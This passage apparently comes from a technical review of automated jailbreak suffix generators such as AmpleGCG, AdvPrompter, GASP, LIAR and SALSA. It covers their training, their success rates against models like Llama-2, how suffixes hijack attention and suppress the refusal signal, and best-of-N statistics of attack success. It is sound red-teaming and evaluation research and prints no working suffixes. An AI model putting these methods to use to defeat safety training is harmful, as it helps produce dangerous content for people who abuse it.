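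The generator that started from random weights can hardly have learned much English from 318 requests, yet its suffixes still worked on more than 70% of the test requests. This suggests that many suffixes work without being closely tailored to the request.

### Requests unlike the training data

The training requests and all the test requests so far come from AdvBench. Liao and Sun made sure that no request appeared in both sets, but near-duplicates could still be split between them. Zou and colleagues had a language model write AdvBench's requests ten at a time, imitating five examples from a small handwritten set. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that 24 of the 520 requests ask for essentially the same instructions.

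MaliciousInstruct is a better test of whether a generator can handle unfamiliar requests. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat come from Liao and Sun for plain GCG and from Kumar and colleagues for both generators.

| Method | Suffixes per request | Success on MaliciousInstruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal GCG search, lowest loss | 1 | 39% |
| Universal GCG search, best from each step | 257 | 80% |
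| AmpleGCG | 100 | 90% |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 99% |
| AmpleGCG-Plus | 100 | 96% |
| AmpleGCG-Plus | 200 | 100% |

AmpleGCG's advantage over plain GCG is clearer here than on AdvBench. It succeeded on 19 more requests than the universal suffixes did, with fewer attempts. AmpleGCG-Plus's improvement over AmpleGCG also looks more solid, because requiring a second judge to agree lowers AmpleGCG's success rate from 90% to 79% but leaves AmpleGCG-Plus at 96%.

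Sun and colleagues got much weaker results for AmpleGCG. With 50 suffixes per request, it jailbroke Llama-2-7B-Chat on 44% to 63% of MaliciousInstruct requests and 75% to 89% of AdvBench requests, depending on which of three judges was used.

The gap between this and the 90% in the table could be due to differences in setup. Sun and colleagues allowed half as many attempts and used different judges. They also kept the target's default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, which can make an attack harder. The drop from AdvBench to MaliciousInstruct is harder to explain this way, since they ran both tests with the same setup. But 318 of the 520 AdvBench requests were in AmpleGCG's training data, so some of the drop reflects familiarity with those requests rather than difficulty with new subjects. With 200 suffixes, success rates on both test sets are so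 close to 100% that any such difficulty wouldn't show.

MaliciousInstruct may also be somewhat easier than it looks. Souly and colleagues note that it includes a question about cannabis edibles that GPT-4 readily answers without any attack. Liao and Sun do not report how many of the 100 requests Llama-2-7B-Chat answers without a suffix, so readers cannot subtract that baseline from the attack's success rate.

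The single universal suffix in the table succeeded on 39% of the requests, the same rate as on AdvBench, although the search that found it used only AdvBench commands. A fixed string cannot adapt to the request, so some of AmpleGCG's success on unfamiliar requests may come from suffixes that work on almost any request rather than from matching suffixes to requests.

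## Other generator designs, and whether a suffix must fit the request

AmpleGCG learns from a fixed collection of GCG suffixes and takes the request as input. Other generators work without one or the other. AdvPrompter and GASP improve by testing their own suffixes on the target model, LIAR uses a model with no special training, and SALSA learns from GCG suffixes but generates its own without the request as input. Comparing these four helps separate the effect of training from the effect of fitting the suffix to the request.

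### AdvPrompter: learning from its own best attempts

Paulus and colleagues wanted suffixes that read like ordinary English, because a filter can easily spot GCG's gibberish. Their generator, AdvPrompter, starts from the same pretrained Llama-2-7B as AmpleGCG. For a request $r$, a suffix $s$ and a compliant opening $y$, its training tries to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(r, s) = -\sum_{t} \frac{1}{t} \log p_{\text{target}}(y_t \mid r, s, y_{<t}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{t} \log p_{\text{base}}(s_t \mid r, s_{<t})$$

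The first term is GCG's loss with the $t$-th token of the opening weighted by $1/t$, so good scores on later tokens can no longer make up for an unlikely "Sure". The second term measures readability. It is small when an ordinary pretrained model assigns the suffix a high probability as a continuation of the request, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Ordinary training cannot minimize this loss directly, because a suffix consists of discrete tokens and the gradient cannot pass back through them to the generator's parameters. Paulus and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the generator for good suffixes, but it did not produce an effective attack.

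Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the generator proposes several possible next tokens for a suffix, and the search uses the target model's output probabilities to find which of them lower the loss. Repeating this token by token gives a suffix that is better than the generator would have written alone but still resembles its usual output. In the second step, the generator is fine-tuned on these improved suffixes, so its next proposals are better. The search needs the target's output probabilities but not its weights.

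Unlike AmpleGCG, AdvPrompter learns from how well its own suffixes work. When the target is hard to break, almost none of them work at first, so the generator has few good examples to learn from. Paulus and colleagues therefore also tried a warm start, first fine-tuning the generator on suffixes found against Vicuna-13B, an easier target.

The table shows success rates on 104 held-out AdvBench requests, judged by a list of refusal phrases. The last column is for one universal GCG suffix used on every request.

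| Target model | AdvPrompter, 1 suffix | AdvPrompter, 10 suffixes | Warm start, 1 suffix | Warm start, 10 suffixes | One universal GCG suffix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 33.4% | 87.5% | 35.6% | 85.6% | 36.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 19.5% | 67.5% | 23.1% | 74.7% | 29.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.0% | 7.7% | 12.5% | 46.1% | 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3% | 96.1% | 58.7% | 95.9% | 46.2% |
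| Falcon-7B | 78.8% | 98.1% | 79.1% | 98.3% | 58.5% |
| Pythia-12B | 80.3% | 100% | 84.6% | 100% | 96.8% |

The warm start makes little difference on most models, but on Llama-2 it raises success with ten suffixes from 7.7% to 46.1%. This shows that readable suffixes that work on Llama-2 exist. Since the extra examples came from attacks on a different model, the original generator failed on Llama-2 at least partly because its training had trouble getting started.

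They are less readable than the others, though. Paulus and colleagues measure readability by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a language model would be choosing among at each position. Lower values mean more predictable text. The suffixes for Vicuna-7B have an average perplexity of 12, compared with about 91,000 for GCG's. The suffixes for Llama-2 average 87, or 159 after the warm start, so higher success on this model came with less readable text.

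Readable suffixes can also change the meaning of the request, a weakness that gibberish mostly avoids. In one example from the paper, the suffix turned a request for help with bullying into a question about recognizing it. The target gave a harmless answer, but the phrase list counted it as a success. With StrongREJECT, a stricter GPT-4-based judge by Souly and colleagues, AdvPrompter's success rate on Vicuna-7B falls from 87.5% to 72.8% with ten suffixes, and from 33.4% to 22.7% with one.

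### GASP: feedback from the target's answers

Many closed models do not reveal the output probabilities that AdvPrompter's training requires. *GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) uses only the text of the target's answers. Its generator first learns from readable suffixes that another language model wrote for AdvBench requests. It then proposes suffixes for a request, and a judge scores the target's answers to some of them. A statistical model uses these scores to predict which of the remaining suffixes are worth trying. Finally, the generator learns to prefer high-scoring suffixes to low-scoring ones.

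Without the feedback, the generator did poorly even on Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B, which are easy targets. The suffixes written by the other language model gave it a starting point but did not make its attacks effective.

Basani and Zhang report a higher success rate for GASP than for AdvPrompter, but the gap depends heavily on the test requests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat with ten suffixes, GASP reached 64% and AdvPrompter 7% on a new set of requests that Basani and Zhang assembled. The figures were 63% and 51% on AdvBench, and 38% and 39% on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests.

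Those figures all come from GASP's own judge, which also guided its training. A generator trained this way can learn to produce answers that the judge overrates. On Llama-3-8B, the measured success rate was 71% with this judge, 34% with StrongREJECT and 1% with a phrase list. The phrase list may have missed harmful answers that also contained a refusal phrase, but the gap between the other two judges is also large. With StrongREJECT, GASP still beat AdvPrompter on the new requests to all five open models, for instance by 31% to 4% on Llama-2.

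### LIAR: how far an untrained model gets

*LIAR* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) does not train a generator. It gives a request to GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters and no safety training, and uses the continuation as the suffix. Because GPT-2 only continues the text, its suffixes are readable but have no particular connection to jailbreaking.

This makes LIAR a useful control for AdvPrompter. Beetham and colleagues also tested suffixes from other models, including the pretrained Llama-2-7B that AdvPrompter and AmpleGCG start from. All these results are for Vicuna-7B and AdvBench requests.

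| Source of the suffixes | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No suffix, only repeated answers | 2.8% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-2 | 12.6% | 53.1% | 97.1% |
| Pretrained Llama-2-7B | 11.6% | 54.8% | 97.0% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on biomedical text | 19.7% | 75.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 32.9% | 40.3% | 41.4% |
| AdvPrompter | 26.9% | 84.6% | 99.0% |

AdvPrompter's training raises the success rate of a single suffix from 11.6% to 26.9%. With 100 suffixes, the advantage shrinks to two percentage points, or about two requests. Even the smaller gains may not require learning about attacks, since GPT-2 fine-tuned on biomedical text comes close to AdvPrompter's results.

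The variety of a generator's suffixes matters as well as their individual strength. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the best single suffixes in the table, but another 99 attempts raised its success rate by less than nine points, which Beetham and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in its output. On MaliciousInstruct, by contrast, one GPT-2 suffix was no better than none (25% against 27%), yet trying 100 different suffixes succeeded on every request, while 100 attempts without a suffix succeeded on only 43%.

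The high figures for untrained models probably include many false successes. The judge was a phrase list applied to roughly the first 30 tokens of each answer, and a random continuation can easily turn a request into a harmless one. Beetham and colleagues acknowledge that longer suffixes are more likely to do this.

Training matters much more on a harder target such as Llama-2-7B-Chat. Beetham and colleagues tried GPT-2 and five other small models against it, and none succeeded on more than 9% of requests with 100 suffixes. AdvPrompter reached 46% with ten suffixes after its warm start, and AmpleGCG reached 93% with 100. The studies used different judges, but that hardly explains so large a gap. A high success rate on Llama-2 is therefore much stronger evidence that a generator has learned something than a high rate on Vicuna, which is weak evidence.

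### SALSA: a generator that never sees the request

Rajput and Subramanyam's generator, SALSA, produces gibberish suffixes like GCG's but does not take the request as input. It learns what successful suffixes look like in general and samples new ones that a user can attach to any request.

SALSA is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress examples and reconstruct them. The encoder maps a suffix $s$ to a normal distribution $q_\phi(z \mid s)$ over a latent variable $z$, a list of numbers that summarizes the suffix. The decoder reconstructs the suffix from $z$. It gives the suffix a probability $p_\theta(s \mid z)$, calculated as for AmpleGCG but with $z$ in place of the request.

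Training maximizes the following quantity, averaged over the suffixes in the training data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\phi(z \mid s)}\big[\log p_\theta(s \mid z)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z \mid s)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. With this term alone, the encoder could scatter the summaries anywhere, and a randomly chosen $z$ would probably decode to something meaningless. The second term prevents this by penalizing the KL divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal distribution. The weight $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. After training, the encoder is no longer needed, and decoding a $z$ drawn from the standard normal distribution gives a new suffix.

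Both networks are tiny compared with a seven-billion-parameter language model. For each request, SALSA takes about 0.04 seconds to produce 100 suffixes, while AmpleGCG-Plus takes 3.5 seconds. This difference matters little in practice, since obtaining and judging 100 answers takes far longer. SALSA's suffixes also don't depend on the request, so one batch could serve every request.

The training data are 1,686 GCG suffixes, whereas AmpleGCG-Plus used millions of pairs. The 1,686 suffixes come from searches on three model families: 1,274 from Gemma 2, 299 from Qwen2.5 and 113 from Llama 3.1. Rajput and Subramanyam kept suffixes from the middle of each search as well as the final ones. They reason that a suffix that works on only one family has less influence in a mixed collection, but this mixture is uneven, with about three-quarters of the suffixes coming from Gemma 2.

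With 100 suffixes per request, SALSA succeeded on 96% of AdvBench requests to Llama-2-13b-chat and on all requests to Vicuna-7B and a Mistral model. Five further runs on the Llama model averaged 98.6%. AmpleGCG-Plus did about equally well in the same tests, but its training suffixes came from Llama-2-13b-chat, while none of SALSA's came from the target models.

SALSA also succeeded on 85% of MaliciousInstruct requests to Llama-2-13b-chat according to one judge and 97% according to another. On three newer open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, it succeeded on every AdvBench request. Rajput and Subramanyam do not report how often those three models comply without a suffix, so the last result is harder to interpret.

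### A bound that allows almost anything

Rajput and Subramanyam offer a theoretical reason to expect SALSA's suffixes to work about as well as the ones it learned from. Let $J(s)$ be the probability that suffix $s$ succeeds on a random request, and let $\text{Succ}(p)$ be the average of $J(s)$ when $s$ comes from a distribution $p$. If $p_A$ picks at random from the training suffixes and $p_\theta$ is the generator, then

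$$\big|\,\text{Succ}(p_\theta) - \text{Succ}(p_A)\,\big| \;\le\; \|p_\theta - p_A\|_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s \big|p_\theta(s) - p_A(s)\big|$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no strings.

The inequality is correct, but it gives almost no information about a generator that writes new suffixes. The probability that a suffix is one of the 1,686 in the training data is 1 under $p_A$ and $c$ under the generator, where $c$ is the share of its output that it copies. The distance is therefore at least $1 - c$.

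Suppose 10% of the generator's suffixes are copies and the training suffixes succeed 10% of the time. The distance is at least 0.9, so the bound allows any generator success rate from 0% to 100%. The bound could guarantee a rate within ten points of the training suffixes' rate only if at least 90% of the output were copies, which would leave little reason to train a generator.

Rajput and Subramanyam call the argument an intuition and note that the training data are only a sample. They hope the generator is close to a broader distribution of GCG suffixes, most of them undiscovered. That may be true, but 1,686 examples are far too few to measure the distance between two distributions over so many possible strings.

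A more useful bound might treat two distributions as close when their strings are similar, even if few are identical. It would have to assume that similar suffixes have similar success rates. That assumption is doubtful, since changing one or two tokens in a GCG candidate can turn a success into a failure.

The evidence for SALSA is therefore experimental, including the comparison on GPT-4o, where the generator did somewhat better than random picks from its training data. The bound neither predicts nor explains that improvement.

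### How widely a single suffix works

SALSA could succeed only if some suffixes work on many different requests. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, measured how common such suffixes are. They ran 300 GCG searches on Gemma 2 2B, each for a different request, and added suffixes from intermediate steps to get about 1,200. They tried each suffix on 741 requests from AdvBench and StrongREJECT, nearly 900,000 combinations, and used a fine-tuned classifier to judge the results.

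Universality here means the share of the 741 requests on which a suffix succeeds. GCG had fitted each suffix to a single request, but most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Universality also depends on the model. In a smaller experiment, it averaged 35% on Qwen2.5, 11% on Gemma 2 and 2% on Llama 3.1.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) asked whether a suffix works better on requests that resemble the one it was made for. For each of four models, they generated 100 suffixes per request for 100 requests and tested every suffix on the other 99 requests. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted success from the similarity between the original request and the new one, accounting for differences in request difficulty and suffix strength.

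Similarity accounted for less than 5% of the variation in every case. Adding differences between individual requests and between individual suffixes raised the total to 61–79%. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Knowing which requests are easy and which suffixes are strong is therefore much more useful than knowing which request a suffix was made for.

Similarity is still related to success, though. When Ball and colleagues measured it from the target model's own internal activity, an increase of one standard deviation nearly doubled the odds of success on Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, but raised them by only 6% on Vicuna. Generators have the most room for improvement on Llama 2, so even a weak relationship could matter there. The statistical model also cannot represent a suffix that fits a request well without being similar to it in this sense.

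A small experiment in *AnchorRep* suggests that a longer search may make a suffix less general. Among 15 suffixes from five source models, those with a high loss, which would count as failures under GCG, succeeded on 71% of attempts with other requests. The most general suffix succeeded on 93% and also had a high loss. With so few suffixes and so many source models, this could be a coincidence, but it is consistent with the finding that a low loss predicts success poorly.

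### What strong suffixes do inside the model

Ben-Tov and colleagues also investigated why some suffixes work so widely. After the user's text, the software running a chat model adds a few marker tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's, and the model begins its answer after them. Information from the request and the suffix reaches the marker tokens through attention, the part of a language model that lets each position draw on earlier ones.

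Researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to the markers, which made nearly all of the attacks fail. Blocking attention from the suffix to other positions had much less effect. With attention to the markers blocked, the attacks usually failed even when the researchers wrote a compliant opening for the model, so the suffix does more than make the model begin with "Sure".

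In a second experiment, Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the reverse. They paired successful and failed attacks on the same request, then copied the attention output at the marker positions from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Much of a suffix's effect therefore occurs at the few positions just before the answer.

To compare suffixes, they calculated how much each part of the input contributes to the attention output at the last of these positions. If $Y_i$ is the contribution of token $i$ in one layer of the model, and $Y$ is the sum over all tokens, the dominance of a suffix is

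$$D_{\text{suffix}} = \frac{\big\langle \sum_{i \in \text{suffix}} Y_i,\; Y \big\rangle}{\|Y\|^2}$$

The scores of all the parts add up to 1, so a suffix with a score of 0.9 leaves 0.1 for everything else, including the request. GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other text of similar length, including handwritten jailbreak instructions. In some layers they supplied nearly all of the output, and the request contributed almost nothing.

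More universal suffixes tended to be more dominant, with a rank correlation of 0.55 among 350 suffixes for Gemma 2 and 0.62 among 100 for Qwen2.5. Ben-Tov and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at attacks that the model had refused, so dominance is not simply a by-product of success. When they changed GCG's objective to favour dominance, average universality rose on all three models, from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2. This suggests that dominance helps to cause universality.

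Correlations of this size leave much unexplained. The most universal suffixes were all highly dominant, but high dominance is not enough to make a suffix universal. Universality presumably also depends on what the suffix contributes at those positions.

Ball and colleagues studied suffixes using the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Suffixes that pushed the activity further away from this direction worked on more requests, and requests that produced less activity along it without a suffix were easier to jailbreak. A dominant suffix may work by suppressing the signal that the request is harmful. That signal is similar across many requests, so one suffix can suppress it without being tailored to the subject. The model can still answer the specific request because later positions can draw on the request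 directly.

This explanation applies to GCG's gibberish and may not extend to readable suffixes. The handwritten jailbreaks that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested were much less dominant than GCG suffixes. AdvPrompter's suffixes may rely more on giving the request an innocent context, so the choice of suffix may depend more on the request.

### Does it help to show the generator the request?

The need for readable suffixes is one of the main arguments for conditioning, meaning that the generator reads the request before it writes. Paulus and colleagues point out that a fixed suffix cannot adapt to a request's grammar or subject. A phrase about a lecture or a novel may follow naturally from one request and make no sense after another.

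The AdvPrompter paper also argues that fitting the suffix to the request makes attacks more successful, but its results are mixed. A single universal GCG suffix did better than one AdvPrompter suffix on both Vicuna models and on Pythia, and worse on Mistral and Falcon. On Llama-2 the two were equal without the warm start, and AdvPrompter did better with it. GCG suffixes have the advantage of not needing to be readable, but a fixed readable suffix from AutoDAN, a slower search for natural-looking text, also did well. It succeeded on 63% of requests to Vicuna-7B, compared with 36% for AdvPrompter at its best.

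When Paulus and colleagues ran GCG separately for each training request, it succeeded on 99% of requests to Vicuna-7B and 24% to Llama-2. Their universal suffixes succeeded on 55% and 0.3% of the same requests. This gap may not mean that a suffix must fit the request. Zou and colleagues' universal suffix worked on most unseen requests to Llama-2, so the 0.3% probably reflects a poor search rather than a limit on fixed suffixes. The separate searches also used far more computing, because GCG ran a full search for every request.

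Fitting a suffix closely to one task can also make it less effective on other models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) studied instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Suffixes made for a single task did better than universal ones on the source model (61% versus 48%) but worse on a larger model from the same family (25% versus 36%).

Among generators of gibberish suffixes, the closest comparison is between AmpleGCG-Plus, which takes the request as input, and SALSA, which doesn't. Their success rates on open models are almost the same with 100 suffixes, so a generator can score high without conditioning on the request. Conditioning could still help with fewer attempts, because success rates so close to 100% would hide any difference. The two generators also differ in design, training data and source models, and any of these could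 offset a benefit from conditioning.

A better experiment would use a single conditional generator and swap its suffixes between requests. Any drop in their success rate would measure how much the generator gains from reading the request. The findings of Ball and colleagues suggest that the drop would be small on Vicuna and larger on Llama 2.

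## How many weak suffixes add up to a high success rate

One SALSA suffix succeeds on about 5% of requests to Llama-2-13b-chat, but trying 100 suffixes per request succeeds on 96%. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the success rate of one suffix and n is the number tried, predicts that rise fairly well. It predicts far too high a success rate for AmpleGCG, because requests differ in difficulty and the generator's suffixes are not independent.

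### Equal and independent attempts

Suppose that every suffix has the same probability $p$ of succeeding on every request. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, so that knowing one suffix failed would not help anyone predict whether the next one will. A single attempt then fails with probability $1-p$, and all $N$ attempts on a request fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The attack breaks the request if at least one attempt succeeds, so

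$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-(1-p)^N$$

When $p$ is small, this is close to $1-e^{-Np}$, where $Np$ is the expected number of successes. The chance of at least one success on a request is therefore about 63% when the expected number is one, 95% when it is three and 99% when it is five. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which every attempt has a 1% chance of success. The success rate reaches about 60% with 90 attempts and 98% with 400.

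Rajput and Subramanyam measured SALSA's success rate on 100 AdvBench requests with seven different numbers of suffixes. The table compares their results with the formula.

| Suffixes per request | Measured | Formula, $p$ = 5% | Formula, $p$ from 2.2% to 11.2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 2–11% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% | 28–83% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% | 42–95% |
| 35 | 80% | 83% | 53–98% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% | 66% to over 99% |
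| 75 | 92% | 98% | 80% to over 99% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% | 89% to over 99% |

With $p$ = 5%, the formula is never more than eight percentage points off. This close fit is partly luck, because the 5% comes from just five successes in 100 attempts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2% to 11.2%, using the Wilson method that Rajput and Subramanyam use elsewhere in their paper. The predictions vary widely across that interval, as the last column shows. Setting $p$ to 4% would fit about as well, with predictions of 46%, 64%, 76%, 87%, 95% and 98% for 15 to 100 suffixes.

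Another way to check the formula is to calculate the $p$ that would produce each measured success rate. This gives 4.3%, 5.1% and 4.5% for 15, 25 and 35 suffixes, then 3.6%, 3.3% and 3.2% for 50, 75 and 100. Differences in difficulty between requests would produce such a decline, because later attempts matter only for requests on which the earlier ones failed. But the run with 100 suffixes was unlucky. The five further runs at that number averaged 98.6%, which implies a $p$ of 4.2%, so the evidence for a decline is weak.

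Rajput and Subramanyam conclude from the steep curve that success is spread over a broad range of individually weak suffixes. The curve rules out a generator that mostly repeats a few reliable strings, since it would already do well with one attempt, but not one that occasionally produces a very strong suffix. If 5% of SALSA's suffixes worked on every request and the rest on none, the success rate would still be 5% with one suffix and 99% with 100. Ben-Tov and colleagues' measurements on Gemma 2 suggest something in between, with many weak suffixes and a few strong ones.

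The formula also applies to requests without a suffix, since even a tiny chance of a harmful answer adds up over repeated tries if the model's answers vary. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat each of 50 unmodified requests 100 times. Their language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, compared with none when the model answered once. An informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. A success rate for 100 suffixes therefore needs a baseline of 100 attempts without a suffix, sampled with the same settings.

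### AmpleGCG falls well short of the formula

When AmpleGCG generated 50 suffixes per request for Llama-2-7B-Chat, Liao and Sun found that an average of 4.46 succeeded on each request it broke, a per-attempt success rate of 8.9%. Including the 17 requests it did not break lowers the rate to 7.4%.

With these two rates, the formula predicts success on 99% and 98% of requests, but measured success was 83%. Of 100 requests, 17 resisted all 50 suffixes, when the formula predicts only one or two. Chance alone could hardly explain a gap that large.

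### Requests of unequal difficulty

One cause is that the formula uses a single $p$ for all requests. Suppose every request has a $p$ of 5%. Then 100 attempts per request would break 99% of them. If instead a tenth of the requests have a $p$ of 50% and the rest cannot be broken, the average is still 5%, and a test with one attempt per request would give the same result. But 100 attempts per request would break only 10% of the requests, and more attempts would not raise that figure.

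If request $i$ has its own success probability $p_i$, the correct formula is

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^N$$

If the attempts on each request are independent, putting the average of the $p_i$ into the simple formula can overestimate ASR@N but never underestimate it, because $(1-p)^N$ is a convex function of $p$. If two requests start out equally difficult, making one harder and the other easier by the same amount in $p$ raises the chance that all $N$ attempts fail on the harder one by more than it lowers that chance on the easier one.

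Liao and Sun's comparison of decoding methods can isolate this effect. In their random sampling, the generator draws each suffix independently, so any shortfall from the simple formula's prediction must come from differences between requests. This holds even when suffixes repeat, because $p_i$ already includes the chance of drawing a useless copy. With 50 random suffixes per request, the attack broke 82% of requests and found about six different successful suffixes for each broken request. The average $p$ was therefore at least 9.8%, for which the simple formula predicts a 99% success rate. Unequal difficulty seems able to cause a shortfall of about 17 points without correlated attempts.

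The inequality does not have to be extreme for the simple formula to fail badly, and no request has to be close to impossible. Suppose that 40 of the 100 requests had a $p$ of 1.8% and the other 60 had a $p$ of 11%. The average would be 7.3%, almost the same as AmpleGCG's. The correct formula then gives success rates of 84%, 93% and 99% for 50, 100 and 200 suffixes, and Liao and Sun measured 83%, 93% and 99%. These values of $p$ were chosen to fit the known measurements, and other combinations would fit too.

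Unequal difficulty can also change which of two methods looks better. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024), a paper on writing programs with language models, illustrates this with two invented sets of three problems. The chances of solving each problem per attempt are 0.1%, 70% and 90% in the first set, and 5%, 10% and 25% in the second. With one attempt, the success rate is 53% on the first set and 13% on the second. With more attempts, the first set soon levels off at about two problems out of three, and the second is ahead by the eleventh attempt.

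The same thing happens in real attacks. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked GPT-4.1-mini, a closed OpenAI model, with ADV-LLM, Sun and colleagues' suffix generator, and with a method that only makes random changes to the letters of a request. ADV-LLM succeeded more often with one attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. With 1,000 attempts, the random changes succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the success rate as a curve over the number of attempts.

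### Suffixes that succeed or fail together

The other cause is correlation between attempts on the same request. If two suffixes differ by one token and the first fails, the second will probably fail too, so testing it adds little.

In another invented example, every request has the same $p$ of 5%, and the 100 suffixes consist of 20 clusters of five near-copies. If the members of a cluster always succeed or fail together, the suffixes amount to only 20 independent attempts. The success rate is then $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, instead of the 99% expected from 100 independent suffixes. The expected number of successful suffixes is still five per request, but successes come in groups of five, so some requests get five or ten and 36% get none.

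Ordinary beam search has this problem, which helps explain why it found more successful suffixes than group beam search but broke slightly fewer requests.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. If there are 20 kinds of suffix and exactly one works on any given request, an attacker who picks a kind at random 20 times has a 64% chance of including the right one, while an attacker who tries each kind once is certain to include it. The penalty in group beam search serves a similar purpose. Vijayakumar and colleagues point out that without it, every group would produce identical output.

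Group beam search violates the assumption of independent draws by design, because each suffix depends on the ones before it. The search also involves no randomness, so running the attack again with the same generator, request and settings gives the same list of suffixes rather than a new sample.

The suffixes also get weaker further down the list. Each group depends only on earlier groups, so a run with 100 groups should begin with the same 50 suffixes as a run with 50. Subtracting one of Liao and Sun's totals from the next therefore gives a rough success rate for each part of the list.

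| Position in the list | Successes over 100 requests | Per-attempt success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–50 | 370 | 7.4% |
| 51–100 | 273 | 5.5% |
| 101–200 | 448 | 4.5% |
| 201–1,000 | 2,674 | 3.3% |

Liao and Sun counted only distinct suffixes, so any repeats would make the later rates look lower than they are. But a decline makes sense, since later groups have to use less likely tokens.

The next 50 suffixes were weaker, but they worked on ten of the 17 requests for which the first 50 had all failed. That corresponds to a success rate of just under 2% per attempt on those 17 requests, compared with 5.5% for the same suffixes on all requests.

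For group beam search, we cannot separate the effects of unequal difficulty and correlation using Liao and Sun's published averages. We would need the number of successes for each request, and preferably the position of each success in the list. The results for random sampling suggest that unequal difficulty has the larger effect, because the shortfall there is about the same size even though the draws are independent.

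### Predicting the success rate for many more attempts

An attacker who automates the process can make thousands of attempts, while a developer testing a model may only be able to run 100 per request. To predict the success rate beyond 100 attempts, the developer needs to know how many requests are very hard.

Roughly, $N$ attempts break nearly all requests whose chance of success per attempt, $p$, is well above $1/N$, and almost none whose $p$ is well below it. The share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts is therefore close to the share with $p$ below $1/N$. If that share shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$ for some number $\alpha$, the unbroken share follows the same power law, and each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by about $10^{\alpha}$.

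Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found both patterns in the same data. They reanalysed attacks that sent randomly altered versions of 159 harmful requests to four models. For any one request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the simple formula predicts. Averaged over all requests, it fell much more slowly, following a power law for three of the models. They also proved that, for large $N$, the average follows a power law if and only if the distribution of $p$ follows one near zero.

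Feng and colleagues turn this into a method of prediction. They assume that the $p_i$ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how many requests have a $p$ near zero, with a smaller $\alpha$ meaning more of them. Averaging $(1-p)^N$ over this distribution gives the expected unbroken share:

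$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \;\approx\; \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

$\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The approximation holds for large $N$, where the second fraction is close to $N^{-\alpha}$.

With $\alpha$ = 0.4 and $\beta$ = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the average $p$ is 9%. If all requests were equally difficult, 100 attempts would break practically all of them. Under the Beta distribution, 100 attempts break 74%, 1,000 break 89% and 10,000 break 96%. Each tenfold increase divides the unbroken share by about 2.5. A smaller $\alpha$ would make progress slower still. (One passage in the paper states the opposite, but its formulas agree with this.)

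To make a prediction, Feng and colleagues count the successes in $n$ attempts on each request and find the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely. Their preferred estimate then starts from the success rate measured at $n$ attempts and uses only $\alpha$ to extend it:

$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}N} = 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}$$

If 30% of requests survive 100 attempts and $\hat\alpha$ is 0.4, for example, the estimate is that 12% will survive 1,000.

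The method was tested on 159 requests from HarmBench with three attacks (ADV-LLM, random changes to letters, and a model that rewrites requests), two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The average error was 12.04 points for the baseline, which estimated each $p_i$ as the share of successes in 100 attempts and put it into the formula.

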